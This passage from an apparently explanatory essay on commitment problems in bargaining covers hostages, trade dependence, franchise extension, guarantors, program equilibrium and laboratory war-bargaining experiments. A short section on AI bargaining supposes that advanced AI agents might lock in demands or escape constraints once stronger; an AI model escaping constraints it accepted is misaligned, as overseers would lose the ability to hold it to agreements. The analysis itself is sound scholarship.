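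A more serious problem arises if party 1 will dictate the terms once it is strong. Party 2 can then expect only its fighting value of 1.3 from next season on, so party 1's best offer drops from 5.32 to 1 + 0.9 × 1.3 = 2.17. Party 2 would rather attack than accept this, unless it could be sure of about 39 per cent of the benefits in every season after the shift.

Party 2 might be able to get such a share if it can close its canneries without going to war. In the repeated quota game, the equal treaty survived the navy's arrival if outsiders could make party 1 lose at least 1.2 a season for closing the waters. Party 2 could impose that loss itself, without warships, if its canning is worth that much to party 1.

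But party 2 also has to be willing to keep the canneries closed. Once party 1 has taken the waters, party 2 has no catch of its own, so almost any payment for canning is better than nothing. If party 1 can buy the service back for half its value, it loses only half as much by breaching. The canning would then have to be worth about 2.4 a season to party 1 to protect the treaty.

### What party 1 can seize, replace or ignore

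Dependence restrains party 1 only if it cannot take what it needs. Oilfields and harbours can keep working under a new owner, so needing them may be a reason to conquer them. Snyder (2016), in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, describes this as the realist objection to the idea that trade brings peace. Realists argue that interdependence makes states vulnerable, and that states may try to escape it by seizing the resources and markets they need to be self-sufficient. Party 1 could capture the cannery buildings too, but it would have more trouble replacing the skills of workers who had fled or who refused to work for it.

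Party 1 must also be unable to find a substitute quickly. Suppose both sides could replace what they get from each other within five seasons of a war. The extra loss would then last only five seasons, and a fight would destroy 0.26 of all benefits instead of 0.35. Party 2 would expect about 5.2 from attacking, more than the best offer of 4.7, so the deal would fail. With these numbers, replacement has to take at least ten seasons for the deal to hold. Very patient parties would care even less about a temporary loss. If δ is 0.99, the first ten seasons make up less than a tenth of the value of all future catches.

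Finally, the loss has to matter to the people who decide. If party 1's ruler wants the waters for their own sake and does not care what happens to the coal miners, he will count only a fifth of the benefits as lost in a fight and will insist on 6.4 as before. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) cites work by Patrick McDonald which suggests that the level of trade may matter less for peace than trade policy and the domestic interests that support it. If party 1 has a few canners of its own, they may even welcome a break in trade, because they would do very well without their foreign competitors.

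### Hostages

Parties that do not depend on each other enough can create dependence on purpose. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) examines how trading partners do this by exchanging hostages, which are assets a party forfeits if it breaks the deal. It contrasts credible commitments, in which both sides act to protect a relationship, with credible threats, in which one side acts alone to get ahead of a rival. Both mostly involve irreversible, specialised investments. For example, party 1 could pay for a harbour on party 2's coast that suits only party 1's boats.

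The fishing example shows how large a hostage has to be. If d is again 0.2 and party 1 would lose an asset it values at h by using force next season, its fighting value falls to 6.4 − h and its best offer today rises to 4.24 + 0.9h. That offer matches the 5.6 party 2 could get by attacking today when h is about 1.5, or one and a half seasons' total catch. If party 2 also posts a hostage that it forfeits by attacking, about 0.72 from each side is enough.

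A good hostage is valuable to the party that gives it and nearly worthless to the party that holds it. Williamson illustrates this with a king who has to hand over one of his daughters and should send the ugly princess, because his enemy will be less tempted to keep her. In the fishing example, suppose party 1 hands over gold, which party 2 values just as much. Party 2 could then attack and keep the gold. Handing over any amount of gold adds more to the value of attacking now than to the value of party 1's promise for next season. Gold can work as collateral when a court can order its return, but these two countries have no such court.

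Party 1 must also be unable to rescue the hostage after Party 1 becomes strong. If its new navy would have an even chance of recovering the hostage, the hostage must be worth twice as much, or about 3.

Thomas Schelling discussed hostages well before Williamson. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) considers what people can do when they badly need to make a promise that no court will enforce. A kidnapper may want to release his prisoner but fear that the prisoner will go to the police. If the prisoner commits a crime in front of him, each can inform on the other. Rival firms may exchange shares, so that each suffers if it harms the other. Two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make the island useless.

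*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) adds some stranger cases. Gangs may meet in places so public that neither could get away after massacring the other. A drug ring that employs only addicts holds a hostage from each of them. If two partners tear a treasure map in half, or one carries the gun and the other the ammunition, each needs the other. The last two arrangements are fairly fragile, because a partner who is strong enough can take the other's part.

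Schelling's most elaborate example is a scheme in which every American five-year-old attends kindergarten in the Soviet Union, with each new class arriving before the last one leaves. He sees no chance that the United States would then start a nuclear war. But he is less sure that Soviet leaders would believe this, because neither side can see how much the other values the hostages it has given. For example, a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to prove that he cares about her.

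Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* gives a medieval example of a hostage failing to secure an agreement. King Stephen of England took John Marshal's second son, William, as a hostage to guarantee an agreement. John used the time to bring in supplies and troops. When Stephen returned and threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he still had William's brother, and the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Friedman thinks Stephen's mistake was overestimating how much William mattered to his father. Stephen also could not bring himself to kill the boy, so William would have been a poor guarantee even if his father had been more devoted.

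Schelling thinks the nuclear balance of terror works like a total exchange of hostages. Each country leaves its population where the other can destroy it, which has the same effect as sending everybody to the other country as hostages. This holds only while neither side can use a surprise attack to destroy the other's ability to strike back. Once one side can, it has in effect taken back its own hostages while still holding the other side's.

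Schelling gives an example of how larger forces on both sides can make it harder for either to gain a decisive advantage. Suppose a country needs 100 of its missiles to survive a surprise attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. If the country starts with 200 missiles, the attacker needs just over 200. The attacker needs more than 800 if the country starts with 400, and more than 2,400 if it starts with 800. Schelling calls this picture much too simple to be a strong argument for an arms race.

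He also considers a country that is about to get an absolutely potent weapon for surprise attack. Such a country may have good reason to give the weapon up to avoid a preventive attack, if it can find a believable way to do so. Giving a hostage might be one way to make such a promise, provided the country could not use the weapon to free the hostage.

### Unequal dependence as a weapon

So far, party 1 and party 2 have lost the same share of the benefits when their trade stopped. Suppose instead that party 1 can sell its coal elsewhere and do its canning at home, so only party 2 suffers the extra loss. Even with no shift in power, party 2 would accept as little as 45.5 per cent of the catch to avoid a war, down from 56 per cent. Party 1 could therefore claim up to 54.5 per cent, compared with 44 per cent before.

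In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), Albert Hirschman argued that a country that can interrupt trade with little harm to itself gains influence over a partner that cannot do without that trade. His leading example was Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours in south-eastern Europe.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) extends the argument from pairs of countries to networks. In many large networks a few hubs have far more connections than the rest, so a government with authority over a hub can put pressure on countries it barely trades with. It can watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, and European allies protested. Farrell and Newman attribute much of the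 sanctions' force to America's importance in global finance.

This power depends on law as well as economic weight. Farrell and Newman find that, if they agree, the United States and its allies can monitor the system banks use to send each other payment messages and can shut others out of it. On the internet, the United States can collect information without its allies' consent, but it has no domestic institutions that would let it demand that other countries be excluded.

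Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who developed the older liberal theory of interdependence, expected such imbalances to shrink. In Farrell and Newman's summary of their view, networks have several possible hubs, and other connections fill in over time. Nye has also argued that countries with entangled economies are less likely to launch cyberattacks that would hurt themselves. Both sides may be right over different periods. A country can often find a way around a hub eventually, but that helps little if its rival gains a decisive advantage first.

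Controlling a hub can also protect the weaker side. If party 2 owns the only port from which anyone can export fish, it has leverage over party 1 even after party 1's navy is ready, as long as the navy cannot capture the port. But each time party 2 threatens to close the port, party 1 has more reason to build its own. Party 2 may therefore be best protected if it rarely makes that threat.

Unequal dependence may also make conflict more likely. Monteiro and Debs mention the argument that if trade gives one side more to lose from fighting, its enemy may be more willing to escalate, so the net effect on the risk of war is unclear. The dependent side just gets a worse deal when both sides are fully informed, but without full information, one side may overestimate how much the other needs the trade and demand more than the other will give.

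### Expected trade and present trade

Snyder finds considerable evidence both for the liberal view that trade prevents wars by making them expensive and for the realist view that trade can cause them. Dale Copeland tries to reconcile the two in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). He argues that leaders care more about how much they expect their countries to trade in future than about how much they trade now. A dependent state that expects trade to continue has good reason to keep the peace, but an equally dependent state that expects to lose the trade may fight before the loss weakens it.

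The fishing example shows why expectations should matter. Suppose a fight today would destroy 35 per cent of the benefits, but party 1 might not need the canneries next season. Party 2 can accept a deal if it thinks the chance that party 1 won't need them is below about 71 per cent, and it attacks if it thinks the chance is higher, even though the amount of fish in the canneries today is the same in both cases.

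Copeland focuses mainly on the state that needs the trade more. He gives a simple example in his reply to three reviews of his book, published in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016). Two states each produce 100 units without trade. Trade raises one of them to 110, but because it has specialised, it would fall to 85 if the other cut it off, a loss of 25 units. Trade raises the other state to 107, and it would fall to 95, a loss of 12. The end of trade would therefore shift power against the more dependent state, which may attack to prevent that.

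Patrick Shea, one of the reviewers, objects that the state could rebuild the industries it had given up and get back to 100. Copeland answers that rebuilding would take years, during which the state's rivals might reach 120 or 130. His answer is strongest if the rivals would use their lead to attack the state or extract lasting concessions. Otherwise, a temporary loss should matter little, because Copeland assumes that leaders value the future as much as the present.

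Another reviewer, Richard Maass, asks why the less dependent state would trade at all if trade strengthens its partner. Copeland sees that this state has an incentive to cut its partner off later, or to threaten to. The promise to keep trading is therefore also a commitment problem. Trade can make a promise not to attack more believable, but only if the promise to keep trading is believable too.

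Copeland tests the theory on 40 periods of great-power crisis or war between 1790 and 1991 and reports that 86.7 per cent support it. Benjamin Fordham, the most critical reviewer, argues that this sample is biased. Copeland examines whether tension rose as trade prospects worsened in the years before each crisis, but all those years ended in a crisis or war. He leaves out long peaceful relationships, such as that between Britain and the United States after their 1895–96 dispute over Venezuela's border. The percentage therefore does not show how often leaders expected trade to collapse and stayed at peace anyway. It also depends on how Copeland divides history into cases, because he counts the Cold War as 11 and the Napoleonic Wars as one.

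Leaders' expectations are also hard to establish. Copeland relies on government documents because nobody surveyed leaders at the time about their trade prospects. Monteiro and Debs, citing Snyder, add that such studies do not explain how expectations follow from objective features of the international system. Without that explanation, the theory is easier to apply to past wars than to use for prediction.

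Copeland's most detailed case is Japan's attack on the United States in 1941. By his account, Japanese leaders knew that their economy might eventually recover from the American oil embargo, but they expected the United States and the Soviet Union to overtake them militarily in the meantime. They tried three rounds of diplomacy and moved decisively towards war only in late November, when it was clear that President Roosevelt would not relent. Shea points out that the war came after the trade had stopped, which makes it hard to separate the effect of expected trade from that of present trade. The failed diplomacy gives Copeland some support, since it suggests that Japan held back while it still hoped to get the oil.

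The United States could have ended the oil embargo, but Copeland argues that Roosevelt kept it because Japan would have used the oil to attack the Soviet Union, which was already fighting Hitler. Maass writes that the talks failed because Japan would not commit to leaving the Soviet Union alone. Restoring the oil trade would have given Japan more to lose from a war with the United States, but it would also have given Japan fuel to attack the Soviet Union.

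## Shared control, outside guarantors and staged exchange

Japan would not promise to leave the Soviet Union alone, and Roosevelt would have had little reason to trust such a promise anyway. When the parties can't put much trust in promises, they can try to change what each will be able to do.

In the fishing example, when party 1's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.3 to 0.8, the two sides' claims add up to 1.36 more than the 10 available. To save the deal, the parties have to reduce one of the claims or add 1.36 to the amount being shared.

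### Giving away the vote

Nineteenth-century elites gave poor people the vote even though they must have expected the new voters to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, explain this as a response to a threat of revolution that comes and goes. In their model, the poor can overthrow the elite in any year but gain from doing so only in years of unrest. The elite is therefore a rising party, because it is weak during the unrest and expects to be strong again soon.

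Suppose total income is 1 a year and δ = 0.9, so B is again 10. The poor make up 80 per cent of the population but earn 30 per cent of the income. The government can tax at most 40 per cent of income, because at higher rates everyone would move their capital into untaxed production at home. It shares the revenue equally among everyone, so the maximum tax raises the poor's income from 0.3 to 0.5. A revolution in a year of unrest always succeeds, but it destroys 60 per cent of the economy, leaving the poor with 0.4 a year and the elite with nothing.

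A revolution is therefore worth 4 to the poor. The elite can offer full taxation whenever there is unrest, but in quiet years it has no reason to tax itself at all. If u is the chance of unrest in any later year, this offer is worth

5 − 1.8(1 − u)

to the poor. With u = 0.2, that is only 3.56, so they revolt. The elite would keep at least 6.44 under its own offer and the poor can secure 4 by force, so the claims again add up to more than 10.

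If the elite extends the vote instead, the poor majority sets the tax rate every year, and each side gets 5. The elite would have preferred to promise the poor 4 and keep 6, but nobody would have believed that promise. Extending the vote works because the elite no longer controls taxes, so the rising party can secure less for itself later.

A better organised working class may be less likely to get the vote. If u is above about 0.44, the poor can trust the elite to redistribute without extending the vote, because the elite will soon face another threat. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state without full democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote. They also consider equilibria in which behaviour can depend on whether anyone has broken a promise before. In these, the elite can avoid giving up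 power in more cases, but still not when unrest is rare enough.

Acemoglu and Robinson's historical evidence is mainly about fear of revolution. Earl Grey, the British prime minister, said in 1831 that his reform aimed "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots in Hyde Park in 1866 preceded the Reform Act of 1867, which made working-class voters the majority in every urban constituency. The Conservatives who passed that act lost the next election, which Acemoglu and Robinson count against the theory that the party was trying to win the new voters' support.

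Grey's reform fits the model poorly, though. It left most British people without a vote, and in the model an extension works as a commitment only if it makes the poor a majority of voters. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that adding a middle class to the model would allow for gradual extensions. Fear of revolution also does not show that elites were trying to solve a commitment problem. Many protesters were demanding the vote itself, so granting it was an obvious way to calm them.

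### Why the vote binds when the promise did not

In their model, Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the elite cannot take the vote back, arguing that it is relatively costly to exclude people from politics once they can vote and have formed parties. In the example, an elite that regained power in a quiet year could get at most 7, compared with 5 under democracy, so the vote is safe if taking it back would cost the elite more than 2.

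Extending the vote isn't always hard to reverse. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848. New restrictions took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power the following year. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson allow for such coups, which the poor cannot reliably prevent by promising low taxes. They conclude that very unequal societies may swing between democracy and rule by the elite.

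Elites may also fail to make reforms that would benefit everyone. Rulers can go back on a reform later, so their promise to carry it out is often not credible. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for the 2024 economics prize, attributes the persistence of many bad economic institutions to this problem.

Shared control can stop a party from gaining a decisive advantage, but it does little to restrain a party that already has one. Suppose the fishing countries share control of the navy, with party 2's sailors crewing some of the ships. Party 1 could count on only the other ships in a fight, so its chance of winning would rise to 0.55 instead of 0.8. Party 1 could then secure 4.4 next season, and its best offer today would be 6.04, enough to prevent an attack. But if party 1 could put party 2's sailors ashore overnight and take their ships, its chance of winning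 would still rise to 0.8.

### Outside guarantors

Party 2 could also ask a third country to fight on its side if party 1 breaks the treaty. Fearon (2007) notes in *Fighting rather than Bargaining* that such an intervention could in principle make a deal enforceable and so end a war that neither side has won.

A guarantor helps by lowering party 1's fighting value after party 1 has risen. Suppose party 1 would win with probability 0.8 against party 2 alone but 0.3 against party 2 and the guarantor together. If the guarantor turns up with probability g, party 1's overall chance of winning is 0.8 − 0.5g. Some deal is possible if this is below about 0.61, so g has to be at least 0.38. Holding party 1 to its original third of the catch requires lowering its chance to about 0.42, so g has to be at least 0.77.

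A guarantor's reliability cannot make up for its weakness. If party 1 would still win with probability 0.6 against party 2 and the guarantor together, no deal is possible unless the guarantor intervenes at least 94 per cent of the time. Even if the guarantor were certain to intervene, party 1 would not keep to the original terms. Party 2 adds little to the fight once party 1 has gained its advantage, so the guarantor has to be stronger than party 1 more or less by itself.

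The guarantor also has to stay stronger than the parties. Suppose party 1 will eventually outgrow the guarantor and will then win with probability 0.8. Peace is possible if this takes four seasons but not if it takes three, as with any slow rise to that probability.

Finally, the guarantor must be willing to fight if party 1 breaks the treaty, and its promise to do so is no more enforceable than party 1's. Russia gave Ukraine assurances in return for the nuclear weapons on Ukrainian soil, and later invaded. A guarantor may also take a bribe. Once party 1 is strong, breaking the original treaty gains it about 3.1, and it can offer the guarantor part of that to stay out. Party 2 has about as much to lose but probably less money to offer. A guarantor whose own boats use the waters would be harder to bribe.

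A guarantee can also be too generous, because party 2 may provoke party 1 or demand more than its share if it is certain of help. Benson (2012), in *A Theory of Commitment Design*, calls this moral hazard and suggests that defenders can limit it by leaving some doubt about whether they will help. The fishing treaty allows for some doubt, since any g above 0.77 preserves the original terms. But party 1 could test a doubtful guarantee by closing a small part of the waters and backing down if the guarantor's ships appear. If it loses nothing by backing down, only a certain response will deter it.

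A guarantor country strong enough to restrain party 1 may also be able to impose its own terms on both parties. Party 2 then depends on the guarantor's goodwill instead of party 1's, which is an improvement only if the guarantor wants less from party 2 than party 1 does.

### Starting small and raising the stakes

Party 2 may not know whether party 1 would break the treaty, but it could find out by trusting party 1 with a little at first. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, models a partnership in which neither side knows whether it can trust the other, and the two jointly decide how much to stake.

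*Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) gives a simpler version with a manager and a worker. Each season, the manager chooses a stake, α, between 0 and 1, and the worker then cooperates or betrays her. If he cooperates, each earns α. If he betrays her, the relationship ends, she loses cα and he gains xα. Only the worker knows x. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, cooperating forever at the full stake is worth 10. A worker whose x is 10 or less can therefore be trustworthy, while one with a higher x will eventually betray her.

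The manager wants cheats to reveal themselves while the stake is low. But if they expect it to rise quickly, they will behave well and wait. For a cheat with x = 12, betraying her now is worth 12α, while waiting one season is worth α plus 0.9 × 12 times the next stake. He therefore has no reason to wait if the stake rises by no more than about 1.9 per cent a season. Greedier cheats will still betray her immediately when the stake rises somewhat faster, but none will if it rises by more than about 11 per cent a season.

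Suppose nine in ten workers are cheats with x = 12, and a betrayal costs the manager nine times the stake. If she starts at the full stake, she can expect to lose about 7. She could instead start at about two-thirds of the full stake and raise it by 1.9 per cent a season, which makes the cheats indifferent about when to betray her. If a tenth of the remaining workers betray her each season, she breaks even until the last cheats leave, after about 22 seasons. She then deals only with trustworthy workers, at the full stake. *Starting Small and Commitment*, a related paper, finds that trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at first.

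The manager is also promising to keep to the schedule. If every cheat betrayed her in the first season, she would want to go straight to the full stake in the second. A cheat who foresaw this would behave well for one season and betray her in the next. Hua and Watson therefore look for schedules the manager would never want to change. In these, the stake starts low and rises gradually to its maximum.

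The fishing countries could similarly trade in stages. Party 2 could sell the ten sets of engines that party 1 needs for its warships one set at a time, and party 1 could open another harbour to party 2's boats after each delivery. As long as each delivery adds little to what party 1 can secure by force next season, party 2 risks little and may learn something about party 1.

The tenth set causes the problem because it raises party 1's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.8. Party 1 has good reason to behave perfectly through the first nine deliveries even if it plans to close the waters after the tenth. Party 2 can therefore learn almost nothing from that good record about what party 1 will do with ten ships. Adding more small steps at the beginning would not help, because the last step would be just as large.

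*Starting Small*, by Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, studies a prisoner's dilemma that people play only twice, so the prospect of many later rounds can't keep them cooperating. It assumes that some people will cooperate on principle if they think the other player is likely enough to cooperate too. The stakes should then be larger in the second round, but not too much larger. Party 2 could rely on party 1's principles when it sells the tenth set, but it would be risking most of its catch.

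### Paying in advance

Party 1 could instead compensate party 2 before its navy is ready. But it can only give what it has or can borrow, and this season's whole catch is not enough.

The timing of the payment also matters. Paying party 2 while it can still attack does not stop it from attacking, and neither does handing it gold as a hostage. If the payment is due after party 1's navy is ready, party 1 can refuse to pay. The money has to change hands just as party 2 gives up its chance to attack, perhaps by scrapping some of its own ships. The parties may need an outsider to hold the money until then.

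Fearon finds a related difficulty in civil wars. In his model, a government does not know whether it faces weak rebels or strong ones, whom it can never eliminate. Weak rebels who accept an offer reveal their weakness, and the government will offer them less afterward, so they want a large payment at the start. Suppose fighting is worth 1 a season to the rebels, the discount factor δ is 0.9, and weak rebels have a 0.8 chance of surviving each season. Weak rebels would need about 5 in the first season, but strong rebels would accept anything over 1 and then go back to war. The government therefore cannot use such an offer to tell the two groups apart, and it may fight for a long time to see whether the rebels survive before it makes a serious offer.

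An advance payment keeps some of its value after party 1 gains a decisive advantage, because party 1 cannot take back what party 2 has already spent. Party 1 could still seize whatever party 2 has saved, and the payment does not protect party 2's share of the waters.

### Programs that read each other

A party might also bind itself by letting a computer program make its decisions. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing what to do. A later paper of the same title (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits the idea to a 1988 article by Howard and its formal development to Tennenholtz.

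Suppose the two fishing countries play the quota game only once. Normally both would overfish and get 1. But suppose each country submits a program that keeps to the quota if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise overfishes. The programs match, so both countries keep to the quota and get 3. If one country submits any other program, the other country's program overfishes and the first country gets at most 1, so neither can gain by changing its program.

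Simpler commitments of this kind include legal contracts, in which each side's commitment depends on the other's, and sellers' promises to match competitors' prices, both examples from *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*. Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. This resembles the folk theorem for repeated games, but the players need to meet only once.

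Comparing the text of programs is fragile, because a trivial difference in wording would make both sides defect. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) looks for less fragile programs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) studies programs that run the other side's program instead of comparing its text, so two programs that act the same get the same treatment.

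Once party 1's navy is ready, party 1 can get 4 a season whatever party 2 does. If the governments wait until then to submit programs, no equilibrium can hold party 1 to the 3 a season it gets under the equal treaty. They could do better by submitting them earlier. Suppose the navy will be ready in season 11, and in season 1 both governments submit programs that will control their fishing and their fleets forever. With δ = 0.9, party 1 can guarantee itself only about 20.5, because it may get just 1 a season until the navy is ready, while the equal treaty is worth 30 to it. Party 1 would therefore gladly bind itself to the treaty forever, and cooperation would no longer unravel because the date of the navy's arrival is known.

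In season 11, however, party 1 would want to replace its program, because closing the waters forever would be worth 40 to it, compared with 30 from keeping the treaty. Tennenholtz's result does not address this, because the players choose their programs only once. He also notes that the computer need not have the authority to carry out the strategies it selects. If party 1's admirals still command the ships, they can ignore the program.

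### Commitments made in stages

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, June 2026) starts from Tennenholtz's programs but lets the players commit gradually. It concerns advanced AI systems, which might be able to make credible commitments that people cannot.

Before they bargain, two agents can narrow their options step by step. One might rule out accepting less than half of what is at stake, or hand its later decisions to a successor with particular goals. An agent can also choose whether to learn what the other has committed to, or spend time developing better ways to commit. The bargaining begins once each knows which single program the other has chosen. DiGiovanni later clarified that the agents' own choices determine when this happens, so there need not be a fixed deadline. The programs then determine what each agent demands and what it will do if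 the two disagree.

This ability to commit can itself cause conflict. If one agent has locked in a demand for 50 per cent and the other a demand for 70 per cent, they cannot agree, however much both would lose by fighting. Each agent may even refuse to look at the other's commitments for a while, so that the other gains nothing by making a high demand first.

The model assumes that all commitments are fully credible, so a stronger party cannot replace its program. DiGiovanni expects some real commitments to be less than fully credible but generally doubts that this would change the case for the most promising ways to prevent conflict. Imperfect credibility probably matters much more when one party is about to gain a decisive advantage, because that party may also become able to escape a constraint that looked secure when it accepted it.

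Suppose party 1 puts its navy under a program that will never close the waters. Party 2 can read the program, but it also has to know that the program controls the ships, that party 1 cannot override it, and that party 1 is not building a second fleet outside the program's control. With the numbers used for the guarantor, the program might restrain party 1 for long enough to prevent a war if replacing it took four seasons, but not if it took three.

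## What laboratory experiments have found

All these calculations assume that both parties foresee which promises the stronger side will later have reason to break, and act on that now. Real people may not think that far ahead, and some keep promises they could profit from breaking. Researchers have therefore paid people to play simplified versions of the bargaining models. In a laboratory, they can give two groups the same shift in power and make promises binding for only one of them. A "war" in these games is just a rejected offer that costs both players money.

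### Making the promise binding

Quek (2013), in *Rationalist Causes of War*, had 70 students at Harvard bargain over a prize of 10 points, with each point worth 50 cents in the rounds that counted. The rising player proposes a division, and the declining player agrees or fights. If they fight at this stage, each gets 3 points (5 minus a cost of 2). If they agree, the balance of power shifts and the rising player makes a final proposal. The declining player can still fight, but would then get only 1 point, while the rising player would get 5. Neither player receives anything before the final proposal, so the rising player cannot compensate the declining player in advance for not fighting.

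Everyone played ten rounds, each against a new opponent. In five rounds, the computer made the first proposal binding. In theory, the declining player should then accept any share of at least 3, so there should be no wars. In the other five, the rising player could change its proposal after the shift. It would have good reason to cut the declining player's share to about 1, so in theory the declining player should always fight immediately and take 3.

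Quek also varied what the players knew. Some knew that a war would cost each side 2. Others knew only their own cost and thought that their opponent's was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 4.

| First proposal | Costs of war that players know | Predicted wars | Observed wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | Both | 0% | 17% |
| Binding | Only their own | Some | 23% |
| Not binding | Both | 100% | 63% |
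| Not binding | Only their own | 100% | 55% |

Overall, players fought in 59 per cent of games without binding proposals and 20 per cent of games with them. The rates quickly reversed when the groups swapped rules after round 5. The war rate rose from 22 to 67 per cent in the group that lost binding proposals and fell from 63 to 25 per cent in the group that gained them.

The players also seem to have fought for the reason the theory gives. When rising players were free to change an agreed proposal, they made the other player a worse offer 93 per cent of the time. Declining players apparently expected this, since 89 per cent of the wars without binding proposals came before the shift. In the last three of the ten rounds, the war rate was 65 per cent without binding proposals and 6 per cent with them. Most of the early wars under binding proposals followed offers of exactly 3, which left the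 declining player with nothing to lose by fighting.

In a later set of rounds, the declining player could attack before hearing an offer. The war rate was 73 per cent without binding proposals and 8 per cent with them.

Private information made no significant difference. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2015) reports the same two main results alongside a study of Japan's decisions in 1941. But the experiment was a weak test of private information, because every player's cost was actually 2. A rising player who thinks the other's cost could be anything from 0 to 4 does best to demand 6 or 7 points under a binding proposal, and a declining player whose cost is 2 gains nothing by fighting over either demand. Theory therefore gives no reason to expect extra wars among these players. Quek limits the finding to private information about costs that are not catastrophic.

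### When the best offer falls just short

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, tested a wider range of conditions on 470 students in Nanjing. Their game has two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each. The rising player makes an offer, and the declining player accepts it or fights. A fight at either stage is for all 20 tokens, cancels any earlier agreement, and costs both players. Only the declining player can start a fight, so it risks being offered worse terms but not being attacked.

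Let P be the declining player's chance of winning in the first stage and C the cost of fighting, measured in units of 10 tokens. Fighting immediately is worth 2P − C. In the second stage, the declining player's chance of winning falls to 0.3. If it has accepted 10 tokens, fighting would leave it worse off, so the rising player does not need to offer it more. Peace is worth at most 1 to the declining player, so theory predicts war whenever 2P − C exceeds 1.

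In the baseline version, P is 0.8 and C is 0.5, which makes an immediate fight worth 11 tokens. If P is 0.7, the shift in power is smaller and a fight is worth 9, so an offer of 9 or 10 should prevent a fight. Each of the other versions changes one thing in the baseline.

| Version | Value of fighting first (tokens) | Predicted wars | Observed wars | Observed wars when the first offer was 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
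| Baseline | 11 | 100% | 56.6% | 46.8% |
| Smaller shift | 9 | 0% | 41.0% | 25.1% |
| Binding offers | 11 | 0% | 44.3% | – |
| Two minutes of chat | 11 | 100% | 28.9% | 23.1% |
| Same partner in all rounds | 11 | 100% | 37.4% | 32.5% |
| High cost of fighting | 7 | 0% | 26.8% | 7.8% |
| Low cost of fighting | 15 | 100% | 71.8% | 65.2% |

(The war rates cover fights in the first stage.)

The smaller shift reduced the war rate by only about 16 percentage points, although theory predicts a drop from 100 per cent to zero. One reason is that the players had little at stake. In the baseline version, a declining player who accepts 10 tokens gives up an expected gain of one token, worth about three US cents. Abbink and colleagues note that a risk-averse player may reasonably prefer a certain 10 tokens to a gamble worth 11 on average. Many players probably also thought 10 tokens was fair, since it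 is half of the total.

Those reasons explain peace where theory predicts war, but the wars in the smaller-shift version happened because many rising players were too greedy. About half of their first offers were below the 9 tokens needed, and those offers led to nearly two-thirds of the wars.

When fighting was expensive, 7 tokens should also have satisfied the declining players, but many held out for 10. Abbink and colleagues suggest that they were teaching the rising players a lesson at their own expense. This seems to have worked, because later offers were almost always 10 and wars almost disappeared.

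The two versions that changed the cost of fighting give the clearest support for the theory, because they changed the value of an immediate fight by 8 tokens instead of 2. When the first offer was 10, only 8 per cent of declining players fought if the cost was high, compared with 65 per cent if it was low. A taste for fairness cannot explain that gap, since the offer was an equal split in both cases. The players responded to incentives gradually, with no point at which everybody switched from peace to war. The thresholds in the formal models are therefore better read as a guide to when the risk of war gets high than as a sharp line between safe and unsafe shifts.

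Binding offers reduced wars by 12 percentage points, compared with 39 in Quek's experiment. The stakes may again be the reason. Quek's declining players could expect 3 points from fighting and about 1 from trusting an unenforced promise, a much bigger difference than between the 10 and 11 tokens in this experiment.

Rising players also made poor use of binding offers. They could have satisfied the declining player with 11 tokens over the two stages, but 42 per cent of the time they offered less, and the declining player then fought in 60 per cent of those cases. At other times they offered more than they needed to. On average they earned 3.6 tokens a round, about the same as the 3.7 they earned without binding offers and far below the 9 that theory predicts. Declining players did gain from binding offers, earning 11.8 tokens compared with 10.2 without them.

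### Promises that nobody enforces

In the versions without binding offers, rising players still announced what they planned to offer in the second stage. Declining players ignored these announcements, and they were right to, because the average second offer in the baseline version was about half a token.

Conversation was much more effective. When players could exchange messages freely for two minutes before each round, the war rate fell from 57 to 29 per cent, even though nothing they said was binding. Rising players earned 6.4 tokens instead of 3.7, and declining players did no worse.

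Many pairs in the chat version settled on one of two equal splits, in which the rising player gave either all 10 tokens in the first stage or 5 in each of the two stages. Giving 5 in each stage requires trust, because a declining player who accepts the first 5 gives up a fight worth 11 and then relies on the rising player for another 5 when a fight would be worth only 1. Even so, declining players rejected a first offer of 5 only 31 per cent of the time after chatting, compared with 66 per cent in the baseline version.

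Abbink and colleagues conclude that the effect of chat did not come from making the rising player's plan more believable, because formally announcing the plan still made no difference. That conclusion seems too strong, since the players may have already agreed in the chat on what each would do, in which case the formal announcement would have added no information.

Earlier experiments on unenforced agreements, which did not involve a shift in power, also gave mixed results. According to Abbink and colleagues, Kimbrough and Sheremeta found that side payments reduced conflict only when they were binding. In another experiment, Kimbrough and other colleagues let players settle a dispute by flipping a coin, with the loser still free to fight. Flipping a coin still reduced conflict, so some people accept the result despite the problem Powell saw in drawing lots.

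### Two kinds of repetition

Playing with the same partner in all 20 rounds reduced the war rate from 57 to 37 per cent. The players knew how many rounds there would be, so the unravelling argument predicts war in every round. The players either did not reason all the way back from the last round or did not expect their partners to.

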